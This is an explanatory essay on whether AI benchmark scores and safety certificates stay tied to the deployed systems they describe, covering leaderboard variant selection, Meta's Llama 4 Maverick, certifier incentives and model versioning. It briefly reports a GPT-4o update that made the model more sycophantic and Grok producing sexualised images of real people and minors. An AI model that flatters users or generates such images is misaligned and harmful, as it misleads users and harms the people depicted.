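# Do AI benchmark scores and safety certificates keep their value apart from the systems they certify?

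## What does a benchmark score or a safety certificate claim, and about which system?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, and a benchmark score is a number that summarises how one system did. A safety certificate is a statement by a developer, an auditor or an authority that a system or an organisation met a stated safety requirement. People use both as credentials. A hospital that wants an AI assistant will rarely test the candidates from scratch; it will choose based on published scores and the vendors' certificates. But the system the hospital ends up running can differ from the one that was tested, sometimes under the same product name.

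Most of these systems have a large language model at their core. The model produces text piece by piece, and its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. The weights are only one part of the system the hospital's staff will talk to, and much of the difficulty comes from the other parts.

### How a benchmark produces a score

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers, sets out the steps for producing a benchmark score. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The evaluator decides what to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, and chooses test items. A harness, the software around the model during a test, turns each item into a prompt, sends it to the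 model and records the answer. A grader, which in an automated test is either a program with an answer key or a second language model with a marking scheme, marks the answer. The evaluator then combines the marks into one number.

That last step can change the score substantially. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each item on each attempt, and the harness allows five independent attempts. If the evaluator averages over all attempts, the expected score is 50%. If the evaluator instead counts an item as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, a rule that testers call pass@5, the same answers give an expected score of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

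A score also depends on choices made before grading, including how much randomness the sampling uses, how long the model may reason, and whether its safeguards are on. Two providers can serve the same weights with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has quantised them (stored them at lower precision to save memory). Outputs vary a little even with the randomness setting at zero. The guide therefore recommends that evaluators log the model version, provider, test code version and all settings.

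Published scores rarely come with that log. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run. Readers usually get only a model, a benchmark and a score, as in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". The team traced that number to a collection from the firm Artificial Analysis, where it was the accuracy on the advanced-mathematics part of MATH-500, one version of the benchmark. Model names also vary, so a single model can appear as gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 or OpenAI GPT-4 depending on who reported it.

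### What turns a score into a certificate

A benchmark score is a test result and does not include a pass mark. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the certification trade, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Judging whether 97% is good enough takes a stated requirement and somebody to decide whether the evidence meets it. In certification, an independent body makes that decision and issues a statement that the object fulfils the requirement. The standard uses the term "declaration" for a provider's statement about its own product. Either statement has a scope, the range of objects it covers, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it. Neither statement carries a legal guarantee by itself.

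An auditor gathers information about an object, judges how far it meets requirements set in advance, and writes the conclusion as an audit opinion. A system card is a looser document, the developer's own published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), it can give little detail about how the developer reached the results.

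*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. It consists of claims (such as "the model cannot perform this harmful task"), evidence such as test results, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. A benchmark score can be used as evidence, but whoever writes the safety case then has to argue why that score, from that test, supports a claim about this deployment. The paper defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. People often don't know exactly what that object is when the claim is about an AI system, though they mostly do when it is about an aircraft part.

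### The layers of a deployed system

A message to a typical assistant passes through several parts of a system. The user types it into an interface, which may attach a file or offer some users options that others lack. The deployer's software puts a system prompt before the message, containing standing instructions that the user normally does not see. A router may choose which of several models will answer. A filter, often a smaller model, checks the message for forbidden content. Serving software runs the model's weights and picks each next piece of text according to the sampling settings. The model may call tools such as a web search, and the results become part of its input. Another filter may check the answer before the interface displays it.

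The model proper is the weights. The system is the whole arrangement, including the weights, and its configuration is everything in it that shapes behaviour. Much of the configuration can change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises customers fixed weights for each model ID, but warns that the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can change, occasionally with minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records two changes of this kind. In February the company reworked its serving software so that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster on the same weights. On 13 March it fixed a small bug in the component that processes images for GPT-5.4, which it had released eight days earlier, and told customers that some image tasks might improve. Both changes were improvements, but an image-benchmark score from GPT-5.4's first week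 applies to a slightly different system from the one customers used on 14 March.

The firm that holds a certificate may not control these changes. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications use a model that another company maintains and updates, so the application's owner cannot freeze the configuration after certification. The obvious remedy is to test the whole system instead of the model, but Anka Reuel told NPR that each time the scope widens, from model to system to several interacting agents, it adds more sources of variance.

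A model's name also doesn't always show whether it refers to a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model, and an alias is a public name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. At Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Google Cloud has used the undated name gemini-2.0-flash as an alias for gemini-2.0-flash-001. Google also offers names containing the word "latest", which it switches to each new release after two weeks' notice by email, and it promises only that its "stable" models "usually don't change".

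### One form for every credential

A leaderboard entry and a formal certificate look very different, but both fit into one sentence:

> Configuration *s* showed property *P* under conditions *C* at time *t*, according to evaluator *E*.

Software certification has something similar. In *Continuous Certification of Non-Functional Properties Across System Changes*, Anisetti, Ardagna and Bena build a certificate from a property, a target system, a set of test cases each covering one component of the target, and the evidence those tests produce at a given time, all backed by a certification authority. They also give every certificate a status (valid, suspended, superseded or revoked), which a bare triple of model, benchmark and score lacks.

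An invented case shows what each element does. A developer sells a language model called Heron 3. A laboratory, Brae Labs, puts 400 questions to it, each a request for help in taking more of a painkiller than the licensed maximum. A safe answer declines or sends the person to a pharmacist. Heron 3 gives a safe answer to 388 of them, which is 97%. In full:

- *s*: the snapshot heron-3-0301 on the developer's own servers, with the developer's system prompt and input filter, no tools, and the randomness setting at zero
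- *P*: safe answers to 97% of requests for excessive doses
- *C*: 400 single questions in English, one attempt each, with a second language model as grader and pharmacists checking a sample of its marks
- *t*: 12 March 2026
- *E*: Brae Labs, which has no stake in the developer

A pharmacy chain reads "Heron 3: 97% safe" and wants the model for its website.

The first change is to *s*. The chain gets the same weights from a cloud company, without the developer's filter. Suppose the filter had stopped 60 of the 388 requests before they reached the model. Nobody knows how the model alone would have handled those 60, so its score on the same questions could be anywhere from 82% (328 out of 400) to 97%. The chain therefore knows much less about the model's performance than it thought, even though the weights are identical.

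The description of what was measured has also lost detail as it was repeated. Brae Labs counted safe answers to one kind of request. A model that declined every question about medicine would have scored 100%, so the chain cannot infer from the score that Heron 3 will be useful to customers or catch a dangerous combination of two drugs.

The test conditions also differed from real use, because Brae Labs asked single questions and real customers hold conversations. If each question carries an independent 3% risk of an unsafe answer, a customer who asks twenty questions has a 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, chance of getting at least one. Even this estimate is generous, since it assumes that the 3% rate for single questions holds in conversation. Brae Labs never tested what happens when a customer argues with a refusal, so there is no measured rate of unsafe answers for that case.

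The date matters mostly because *s* or *C* may have changed since March without anyone recording it. But the outside world can change too. Suppose that in June the medicines regulator lowers the maximum dose of one painkiller. Some answers that the pharmacists rightly passed in March would then be unsafe, even though Heron 3 hasn't changed.

Finally, if the same figure came from the developer instead of Brae Labs, a reader could no longer infer that somebody without a stake chose the questions and marked the answers. Scores normally come from the developer. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one reporting party. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in set-up may well explain much of that divergence,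 so it does not show that anybody cheated, but it does make a single figure hard to rely on.

The original sentence remains true after every one of these changes, since Heron 3 did give 388 safe answers on 12 March. But the chain can no longer justifiably use it to draw a conclusion about the assistant on its own website.

### How a credential comes apart from its system

There are five common routes.

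1. The name comes to point to another configuration. OpenAI released a snapshot under the name chat-latest on 5 May 2026 and logged further ones on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. A correct score for chat-latest from 10 May therefore concerns a model that the name stopped reaching within three weeks. (The company recommends other names for production use.) Ordinary product names can move in the same way: OpenAI (2026) updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May and kept calling it GPT-5.5 Instant. A bound claim, one whose named system later readers can reliably identify, avoids this problem.

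2. The setting changes. The weights stay the same, but the deployer writes a new system prompt, adds tools or serves different users. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR how difficult it is to make sure that results carry much information beyond the specific settings of the test.

3. Somebody modifies the model, by training it further on new data, for example, or by quantising it. If the change is large enough to require a new assessment, the law speaks of a substantial modification.

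4. A successor inherits the claim. The developer brings out Heron 3.1, and the sales material still has the 97% on it.

5. The certificate concerned the organisation from the start. The vocabulary of ISO/IEC allows the certified object to be a product, a process, a person or a whole organisation, and in practice, as the IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) explains, people most often associate certification with standards for management systems, such as ISO 9001. A vendor with a certificate for its information-security management has shown something about how it runs its business. A buyer who takes it as a finding about the vendor's chatbot has made a mistake that no later change caused. The document that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 invites the same slip, for there, according to NPR, the outside auditor or evaluator is to assess safety practices.

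### Who relies on these credentials

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance from the US standards institute, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Regulators use them too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to show that their model evaluations are valid and reproducible. There is little evidence about insurers. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a submission from a small organisation, asserts that evaluation results increasingly inform underwriting. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how many insurers use them.

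These readers rely on different parts of the sentence. A deployer mainly needs *s* to match the system it is about to deploy. A buyer comparing three systems needs the same *C* for all three, or the comparison means little. An insurer is pricing a future year, so a past result helps only if something ties it to the system that will be running then. A regulator has particular reason to ask who *E* was and who paid. Researchers are in the easiest position, because a statement about one snapshot on one day may be all they want, if somebody recorded the configuration and conditions well enough for another team to repeat the test.

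## Why is a test result worth anything to people who did not run the test?

The pharmacy chain in the invented case could have hired its own testers. It relied on Brae Labs because testing is expensive and the developer already knew much more about Heron 3 than any customer did. Since 1970, economists have studied sales in which the seller knows the quality of the goods and the buyer has to guess. Their theory explains why certificates exist and why a certifier may prefer to reveal very little.

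### Certificates as an answer to unequal information

George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) showed how buyers' ignorance can drive good products off the market. Suppose a safe assistant is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth 40 and costs 20. Half of the assistants on sale are safe, but buyers can't tell which, so they will pay at most 70, the average value. Sellers would lose money on safe assistants at that price, so they stop offering them. Once buyers realise this, the price falls to 40.

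A certificate would solve the problem if buyers believed it. A supplier of safe assistants could then charge 100 again, and could afford to spend up to 20 on getting certified.

Michael Spence's work on signalling, which began with a 1973 paper on the job market, explains when buyers should believe a credential. Earning it has to cost bad sellers so much more than good ones that the bad sellers don't try. Suppose a certificate raises the price of an unsafe assistant by 60. If the supplier can pass the test for 30, it will, and the certificate no longer separates safe assistants from unsafe ones. If passing would cost 70, perhaps because the supplier would have to rebuild the product, only safe assistants will carry the certificate. Spence's own example was education, which in his model could sort workers even if they learned nothing useful, so a credential can command a high price even when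 earning it improves nothing.

We might expect sellers to publish the results of a reliable test voluntarily. Asseyer and Weksler trace this "unraveling" argument to four papers from 1978 to 1981. The seller with the best result publishes it. Buyers then assume that any seller who hasn't published is at best second-best, so the second-best seller publishes too, and so on down to the worst. But the argument requires buyers to notice when a result is missing, and they can't infer anything from a missing score if they have never heard of the test.

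The certifier also has its own interests. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied certifiers who learn a product's quality and then choose how much to tell buyers. He found that in some markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum.

A simple example shows why a certifier can earn more by revealing less. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If the certifier publishes exact quality, its most profitable fee is 25. Only the upper half of sellers pay it, so the certifier collects an average of 12.5 per seller. Suppose instead that it gives the same certificate to every seller above a minimum that almost all of them meet. The certificate tells buyers almost nothing, so a certified product sells for about 50, the average. If buyers treat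 an uncertified product as worthless, every seller who qualifies will pay nearly 50 for the certificate, and the certifier earns about four times as much as it would by publishing exact quality.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn about quality. A later model, in Albano and Lizzeri's *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001), lets sellers choose how good to make their products. Sellers choose higher quality when there is a certifier than when there is none, but lower quality than if buyers could see it directly.

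Labels often leave out detail. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on the economics of certification, contrasts two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide gives its expected energy cost. Pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory typically keep the exact test results confidential. Similarly, a buyer of a certified AI system may learn that it passed, but not by how much.

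### Value to the reader and value to the holder

A credential has evidential value if it should change a reader's estimate of how the system will behave. It also has value to its holder through sales, reputation or legal protection, which depend on how other people respond to it. As long as people respond only to good evidence, the credential's value to its holder depends on its evidential value.

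Suppose a buyer starts with a probability of 0.6 that a system is safe, and a test passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, 600 are safe and 540 of those pass, while 400 are unsafe and 80 of those pass. Of the 620 that pass, 540 are safe, so a pass raises the buyer's probability from 0.6 to about 0.87.

Now suppose the buyer is only 70% sure that the system in use is the one that passed. If it is some other system, the buyer knows nothing about it beyond the original 0.6. The probability that the system in use is safe is then 0.7 × 0.87 + 0.3 × 0.6, or about 0.79. The gain has fallen from 0.27 to 0.19, which is 70% of what it was. With *q* for the probability of a match, the general rule is:

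> probability of safety after a pass = prior + *q* × (gain for the tested system)

At *q* = 0 this buyer learns nothing from the pass.

That calculation assumes the other system is unrelated to the tested one, but in practice the two are often similar. Only measurement can show how alike two real versions are, but suppose there is a 50% chance that the other system shares the tested system's safety or lack of it, and that otherwise the original 0.6 applies. The buyer then keeps 85% of the gain (70% from the chance of a match, plus half of the remaining 30%) and arrives at 0.83.

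If replacements tend to be worse, the buyer should have been more pessimistic before the test. Suppose an untested replacement has a 0.3 probability of being safe. The system in use then had a 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51 probability of being safe before the test, and has a 0.70 probability after a pass. The test still adds 0.19, but to a lower starting probability.

The 0.7 must also be the probability of a match *given that the system passed*. A developer might use a slow, cautious configuration for the test and a cheaper one for customers. Its systems would often pass but rarely match, so a buyer who used the industry average of 0.7 would be too optimistic about this developer.

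The holder's benefit does not depend on this arithmetic. If *q* drops from 0.7 to 0.1, the reader's gain shrinks from 0.19 to 0.03, but the vendor can keep advertising the pass to customers who don't know *q*. Legal protection can depend even less on the evidence. Under one proposal for AI auditing, discussed below, a certified developer would get partial protection from liability. If the law attached that protection to the certificate alone, the developer would keep it until someone withdrew the certificate, however much the system had changed.

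### How picking the best variant inflates a score

Developers commonly train several variants of a model, test them all and release the one that scored highest. This is sensible, but its score will overstate its true performance on average. Each variant's score is its true performance plus an error that depends partly on which questions were in the test, and the highest-scoring variant probably had an error that raised its score.

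Suppose every variant of Heron 3 would give safe answers to exactly 90% of requests in the long run. On a test of 400 questions, the standard error of each variant's score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. The table gives the expected score of the best variant, using the normal approximation.

| Variants tested | Unrelated errors | Errors correlated at 0.46 | Errors correlated at 0.90 |
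|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 90.6% | 90.3% |
| 5 | 91.7% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| 20 | 92.8% | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| 50 | 93.4% | 92.5% | 91.1% |

All the variants are equally safe, so everything above 90% is luck and would disappear on fresh questions. When variants differ in safety, part of the winner's lead is real. If real differences account for half of the variance in scores, about half of the lead should remain on a retest.

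Correlation matters because it reduces the gain from picking the highest-scoring variant of a model. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so a lucky set of questions raises all their scores together. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports the two correlations in the table, both measured in a single family of models. The correlation was 0.90 when pooled over all questions and 0.46 for the average score that a leaderboard would use for ranking.

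The difference arises because the average gives equal weight to a mathematics test of 1,319 questions and a general-knowledge test of 14,042. The mathematics test produced 91% of the random variation in the average, and the variants' errors were much less alike on it. But the result depends on the resampling method. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects of the knowledge test instead of single questions, the correlation of the averages rose to 0.92.

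An outsider normally knows neither the correlation nor the number of hidden variants. Yang and Chen therefore calculated how many hidden variants would make a published lead statistically unconvincing at each assumed correlation. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, they examined 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it. They found that 391 lacked statistical support even assuming no hidden variants. Of the few larger leads, one lost its support with as few as three hidden variants, and another, from a later version of the board, remained convincing under every adjustment they showed. Selection is therefore a secondary worry for most neighbouring ranks on that board, because the gaps were too small to mean much even without it.

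Selection does more damage to a pass/fail certificate. In the earlier example, an unsafe system passed 20% of the time. If its developer can try five variants with unrelated errors and show only a pass, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one. The developer of a safe system almost always gets one in five tries. A buyer who sees the pass should therefore put the probability of safety at 0.69, not the 0.87 that applied to a single try. With ten tries, the probability falls to 0.63, barely above the starting point.

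### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. On the usual conversion, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 17-point lead about 52%. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

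"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some companies tested many anonymous variants on the Arena and could choose which to publish. It counts 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories between January and March 2025. Its estimates of how much this raises a rating are inconsistent. The summary of findings gives about 100 points for 10 variants, but the body gives about 50 points for 20.

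Their experiment on the live site is easier to interpret. The team submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The leaderboard's operator, then called LMArena, disputed much of this. According to its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the 100-point figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen amount of noise. LMArena estimated the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, likewise described the effect as an order of magnitude smaller than claimed. LMArena also pointed out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlapped, and that any provider could test as many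 variants as capacity allowed.

The overlap doesn't remove the problem, because a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise. The margins, about 20 points either way, suggest how large the benefit could be. If they are the usual 95% margins and the errors are unrelated, the best of 27 equally good variants would score roughly 20 points too high before any new votes came in. That is much closer to LMArena's figure than to 100 points, but it is still enough to change a ranking on a leaderboard where four models fit into a 17-point gap.

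LMArena also argued that any sizeable boost has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help providers find their best model. This is reasonable if the public gets the winning model.

### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), mentioned "an experimental chat version" that scored 1417 on LMArena. That score put Maverick second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers then noticed in Meta's fine print that this version, which Meta had optimised for conversation, was not the one people could download.

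LMArena responded that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and it released more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection and added the public version to the leaderboard (Willison, 2025). The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and by 12 April the public version ranked 32nd.

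A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users saw to implementations that still needed stabilising. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was leaving to found his own company, as The Decoder noted, so he may not be a neutral witness. But his account fits what Meta's announcement had disclosed, at least about LMArena.

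For anyone who downloaded Maverick, *q* was zero. The score of 1417 was useful to them only as far as the two versions were alike, and the fall from second place to 32nd suggests that they were not much alike in the ways that voters reward. Simon Willison, an independent researcher, told The Verge that the second place had really impressed him and that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print. Once he had read it, he called the score "completely worthless to me". Meanwhile, Meta had enjoyed the publicity. More votes would have reduced the luck in the score, but they would not have helped downloaders, because they would only have measured the model Meta submitted more precisely, and that was a different model.

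The Verge judged that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules, although the leaderboard's policy from the year before (LMSYS, 2024) limited the public board to models that third parties could use. LMArena's September 2025 rules let every provider test multiple variants before release. A score based on pre-release votes counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which guards against a variant ranking high by luck.

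Under the April 2026 rules on substitution, a provider that wants a listing before full public release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena, as the operator now calls itself, removes the model until it can test the public version.

### Do bad certifiers lose their customers?

A certifier that passes bad products should lose the public's trust and then its clients, who have no use for a seal that nobody believes. If that happened reliably, people could trust any certifier that had survived for long. The best-documented cases only partly support the idea that it does.

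TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications*, compared sites that carried the seal with sites that didn't. He judged them by data from SiteAdvisor, a service whose robots checked downloads for spyware and entered single-use email addresses into forms to see whether spam followed. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as the uncertified ones. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman's online summary based on more than 500,000 leading sites, reports that 5.4% of certified sites were untrustworthy.

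Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Sites with something to hide have the most to gain from a seal, and a lax certifier will approve them. Spence's condition fails here because bad sellers can pass too easily. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less after seeing its seal.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants on average failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Neither figure shows that certified sites were better than uncertified ones, because neither accounts for who applied. TRUSTe had a better defence available. Its standards concerned informed choice over personal data, while SiteAdvisor looked mostly for spyware and spam, so a site could meet TRUSTe's standards and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. But visitors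 had reason to take a "trust" seal as a general assurance, and the evidence against it as one is strong. Three years after this exchange, Edelman's published paper still described TRUSTe as the best-known authority in its field, so the criticism had not obviously harmed it much.

The credit-rating agencies did far more harm. Keller Scholl uses them as a warning about AI auditors in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Before the crash of 2008, banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate each package. If an analyst at one agency thought a package didn't deserve the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. This is best-of-N selection again, with the bank choosing among certifiers instead of variants. In Lizzeri's model, certifiers choose how much of the truth to reveal, and competition can lead them to reveal all of it. But the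 rating agencies were competing for clients who wanted a particular answer, so competition pushed standards down.

Scholl thinks the agencies' behaviour made business sense. The penalties were a decade or so away and never threatened to destroy them, but refusing the work would have lost them market share immediately. He finds a mixed record in accounting. Arthur Andersen's clients abandoned it after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts it had audited, but the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. An auditor that earned an extra $100,000 a year by being lenient would cover that fine in under eight years. Scholl adds that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few remain.

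Scholl criticises proposals for independent verification organisations. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, supports one version, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have described a similar one. In Scholl's account, a government sets outcome-based safety standards and licenses private bodies to check developers against them. Developers who opt in and obtain a certificate get partial protection from liability. Scholl expects these bodies to apply the minimum rules as quickly and cheaply as they can, because their clients will choose them on speed and price. He doubts that buyers will object, since much of the harm from an unsafe system would fall on other people.

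Defenders of verification reply that licensing would give verifiers the discipline they otherwise lack. A verifier whose clients fail to meet the government's outcome standards can lose its licence and therefore its whole business, a much heavier penalty than a fine. Freedman also argues that separate verifiers would keep factual questions about safety apart from political ones. Hadfield and Clark would go further by letting the private regulator impose meaningful penalties on developers. Scholl answers that the rating agencies had government approval too. He accepts that assigning auditors to developers at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but says it would also remove the competition that the proposals rely on to improve testing methods.

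Much of this disagreement depends on how soon a regulator would discover that a certificate was wrong, an issue that also arises under California's auditor laws. If an auditor approves a weak filter against harmful requests, users may expose the mistake within days. But if the auditor misjudges a rare but catastrophic risk, years may pass without a visible failure, and a regulator that judges by outcomes would have no grounds to revoke the auditor's licence during that time.

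## Can an outsider tell whether the system in use is the one that was tested?

How much a pass is worth to the pharmacy chain depends on *q*, the probability that the assistant on its website is the system that Brae Labs tested. So far the chain has had to guess *q*. With ordinary software it could check, because security notices list the affected versions and anyone can compare them with the version they run. But a customer using a language model on someone else's servers sees only the model's name, the text it produces and whatever else the provider chooses to send.

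### Bound and unbound claims

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) work out what a name must do for a safety claim to stay attached to a system. They start with an identifier *i*, such as a public model name, and a resolution *r*, the process that leads from the name to a configuration. Examples of resolution include looking up a version number in a software registry and sending a request to OpenAI's servers under the name gpt-4o. A resolution can fail, for instance because the provider has retired the name.

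A resolution has referential stability for the name *i* over a context *C* if every use *c* of the name within that context leads to the same configuration *s*:

> *r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*

The context can be a period of time, a region, a group of users or a mix of these, so a name can be stable for one purpose and unstable for another. Git, which most programmers use to store their code, has several kinds of names. A commit hash is calculated from the content it names, so it can't move to different content. Developers can move a tag, but by convention they don't. A branch name is supposed to move, because it follows the newest work.

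A safety claim about *i*, meant for use in *C*, is bound if *i* resolves to the same actual configuration throughout *C*, and unbound otherwise.

A claim about a model can be true even when nothing ties it to the system now in use. "Heron 3 gives safe answers to 97% of these requests" means both that some configuration did so in a test and that people who use the name Heron 3 now reach that configuration. Brae Labs can establish the first by testing carefully, but the second depends on what the developer's servers do afterwards. If the second is false, the test result is still correct, but people can't use the name to find the system that was tested. A second laboratory that repeats the test and gets 89% can't tell whether Brae Labs made a mistake, used a different method or tested something else. Researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o were in this position in April 2025, after an update made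 the model more sycophantic under an unchanged name. Similarly, an auditor who examines a model before release needs to know whether the provider then released that model.

The definition can be read in two ways. Ristea and Mavroudis first require the same configuration every time, but then call a resolution unstable when the name leads to more than one "materially different" configuration. On the strict reading, a new graphics card in the data centre would unbind every claim about the model. On the looser reading, somebody has to decide which changes matter, which requires knowing how each change affects behaviour. The looser reading is more useful to a buyer but much harder to test.

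### The Grok investigation

In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, could generate sexualised images of minors. X, the social network into which Musk's companies had built Grok, let users alter photographs of real people with a short text request. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, citing the New York Times and a campaign group, gives a figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation of X on 26 January. (Ristea and Mavroudis date the proceedings to late 2025, but only the first reports are that old.)

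According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem. Suppose a tester had correctly written, while the images were appearing, that Grok produces sexualised images of minors on request. To confirm this some weeks later, a regulator would have needed the configuration from that day, but the name "Grok" refers only to the current one. If the current one refuses, the regulator can't tell from the refusal whether the company retrained the model, put a filter in front of it or switched off the feature for some users. The fault could return much more easily after some of these fixes than after others.

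Ristea and Mavroudis's conclusion that the missing version information effectively broke the audit trail for regulators seems too strong for the European case. The Commission is asking whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok before building it into the platform, which is mainly a question about the company's conduct. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced mentioned Grok as a risk. A regulator can establish that omission without knowing which weights were running at the time.

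The Commission will need to identify the system more exactly to check a remedy and make sure it stays in place. Even the product is hard to identify. Vergnolle found that Grok comes in three variants, and part of her argument concerns whether X should have counted Grok as its own service or as a related system. She considers the outcome of the investigation still open.

### OpenAI's fingerprints

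A provider could solve much of this by telling customers which configuration produced each response. OpenAI has done something close to this by including a code called system_fingerprint in responses from one of its programming interfaces. OpenAI says the code identifies the configuration behind the response, and has advised developers to treat a change in the code as a sign that the system has changed.

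Ristea and Mavroudis tested how stable the code is. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names, by sending identical requests in batches of 100. They used the same prompt, account and internet address throughout, set the randomness to zero and fixed the seed (the number that starts off the random choices). Since they deliberately varied only the date, they attribute any variation in the code to OpenAI's side.

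| Model name | Type | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

A customer who recorded the fingerprint on the day of a test and compared it with a later one would have learned very little. Two randomly chosen requests can't match more often than the most common code appears, so the fingerprints would have matched at most 18.8% of the time under the model name with the steadiest fingerprint and at most 7.2% of the time under gpt-4.1. Even in the best case, they would have differed more than four times in five, too often for a mismatch to be a useful warning. Ristea and Mavroudis are right that the fingerprint field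 can't serve as a stable reference, even for dated snapshots.

But the experiment doesn't show that the models behaved differently. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code depends on. A large provider spreads requests over many machines, and if every combination of hardware and serving software gets its own code, one set of weights could produce hundreds of codes without any change that a user would notice. Ristea and Mavroudis report the codes but no comparison of the answers, so nobody can tell how many of the 163 codes under the GPT-4.1 snapshot reflect a difference in behavior. They describe this variation as noise that an outside test must tolerate. They have shown that the names fail the strict reading of referential stability, but not whether they fail the looser one.

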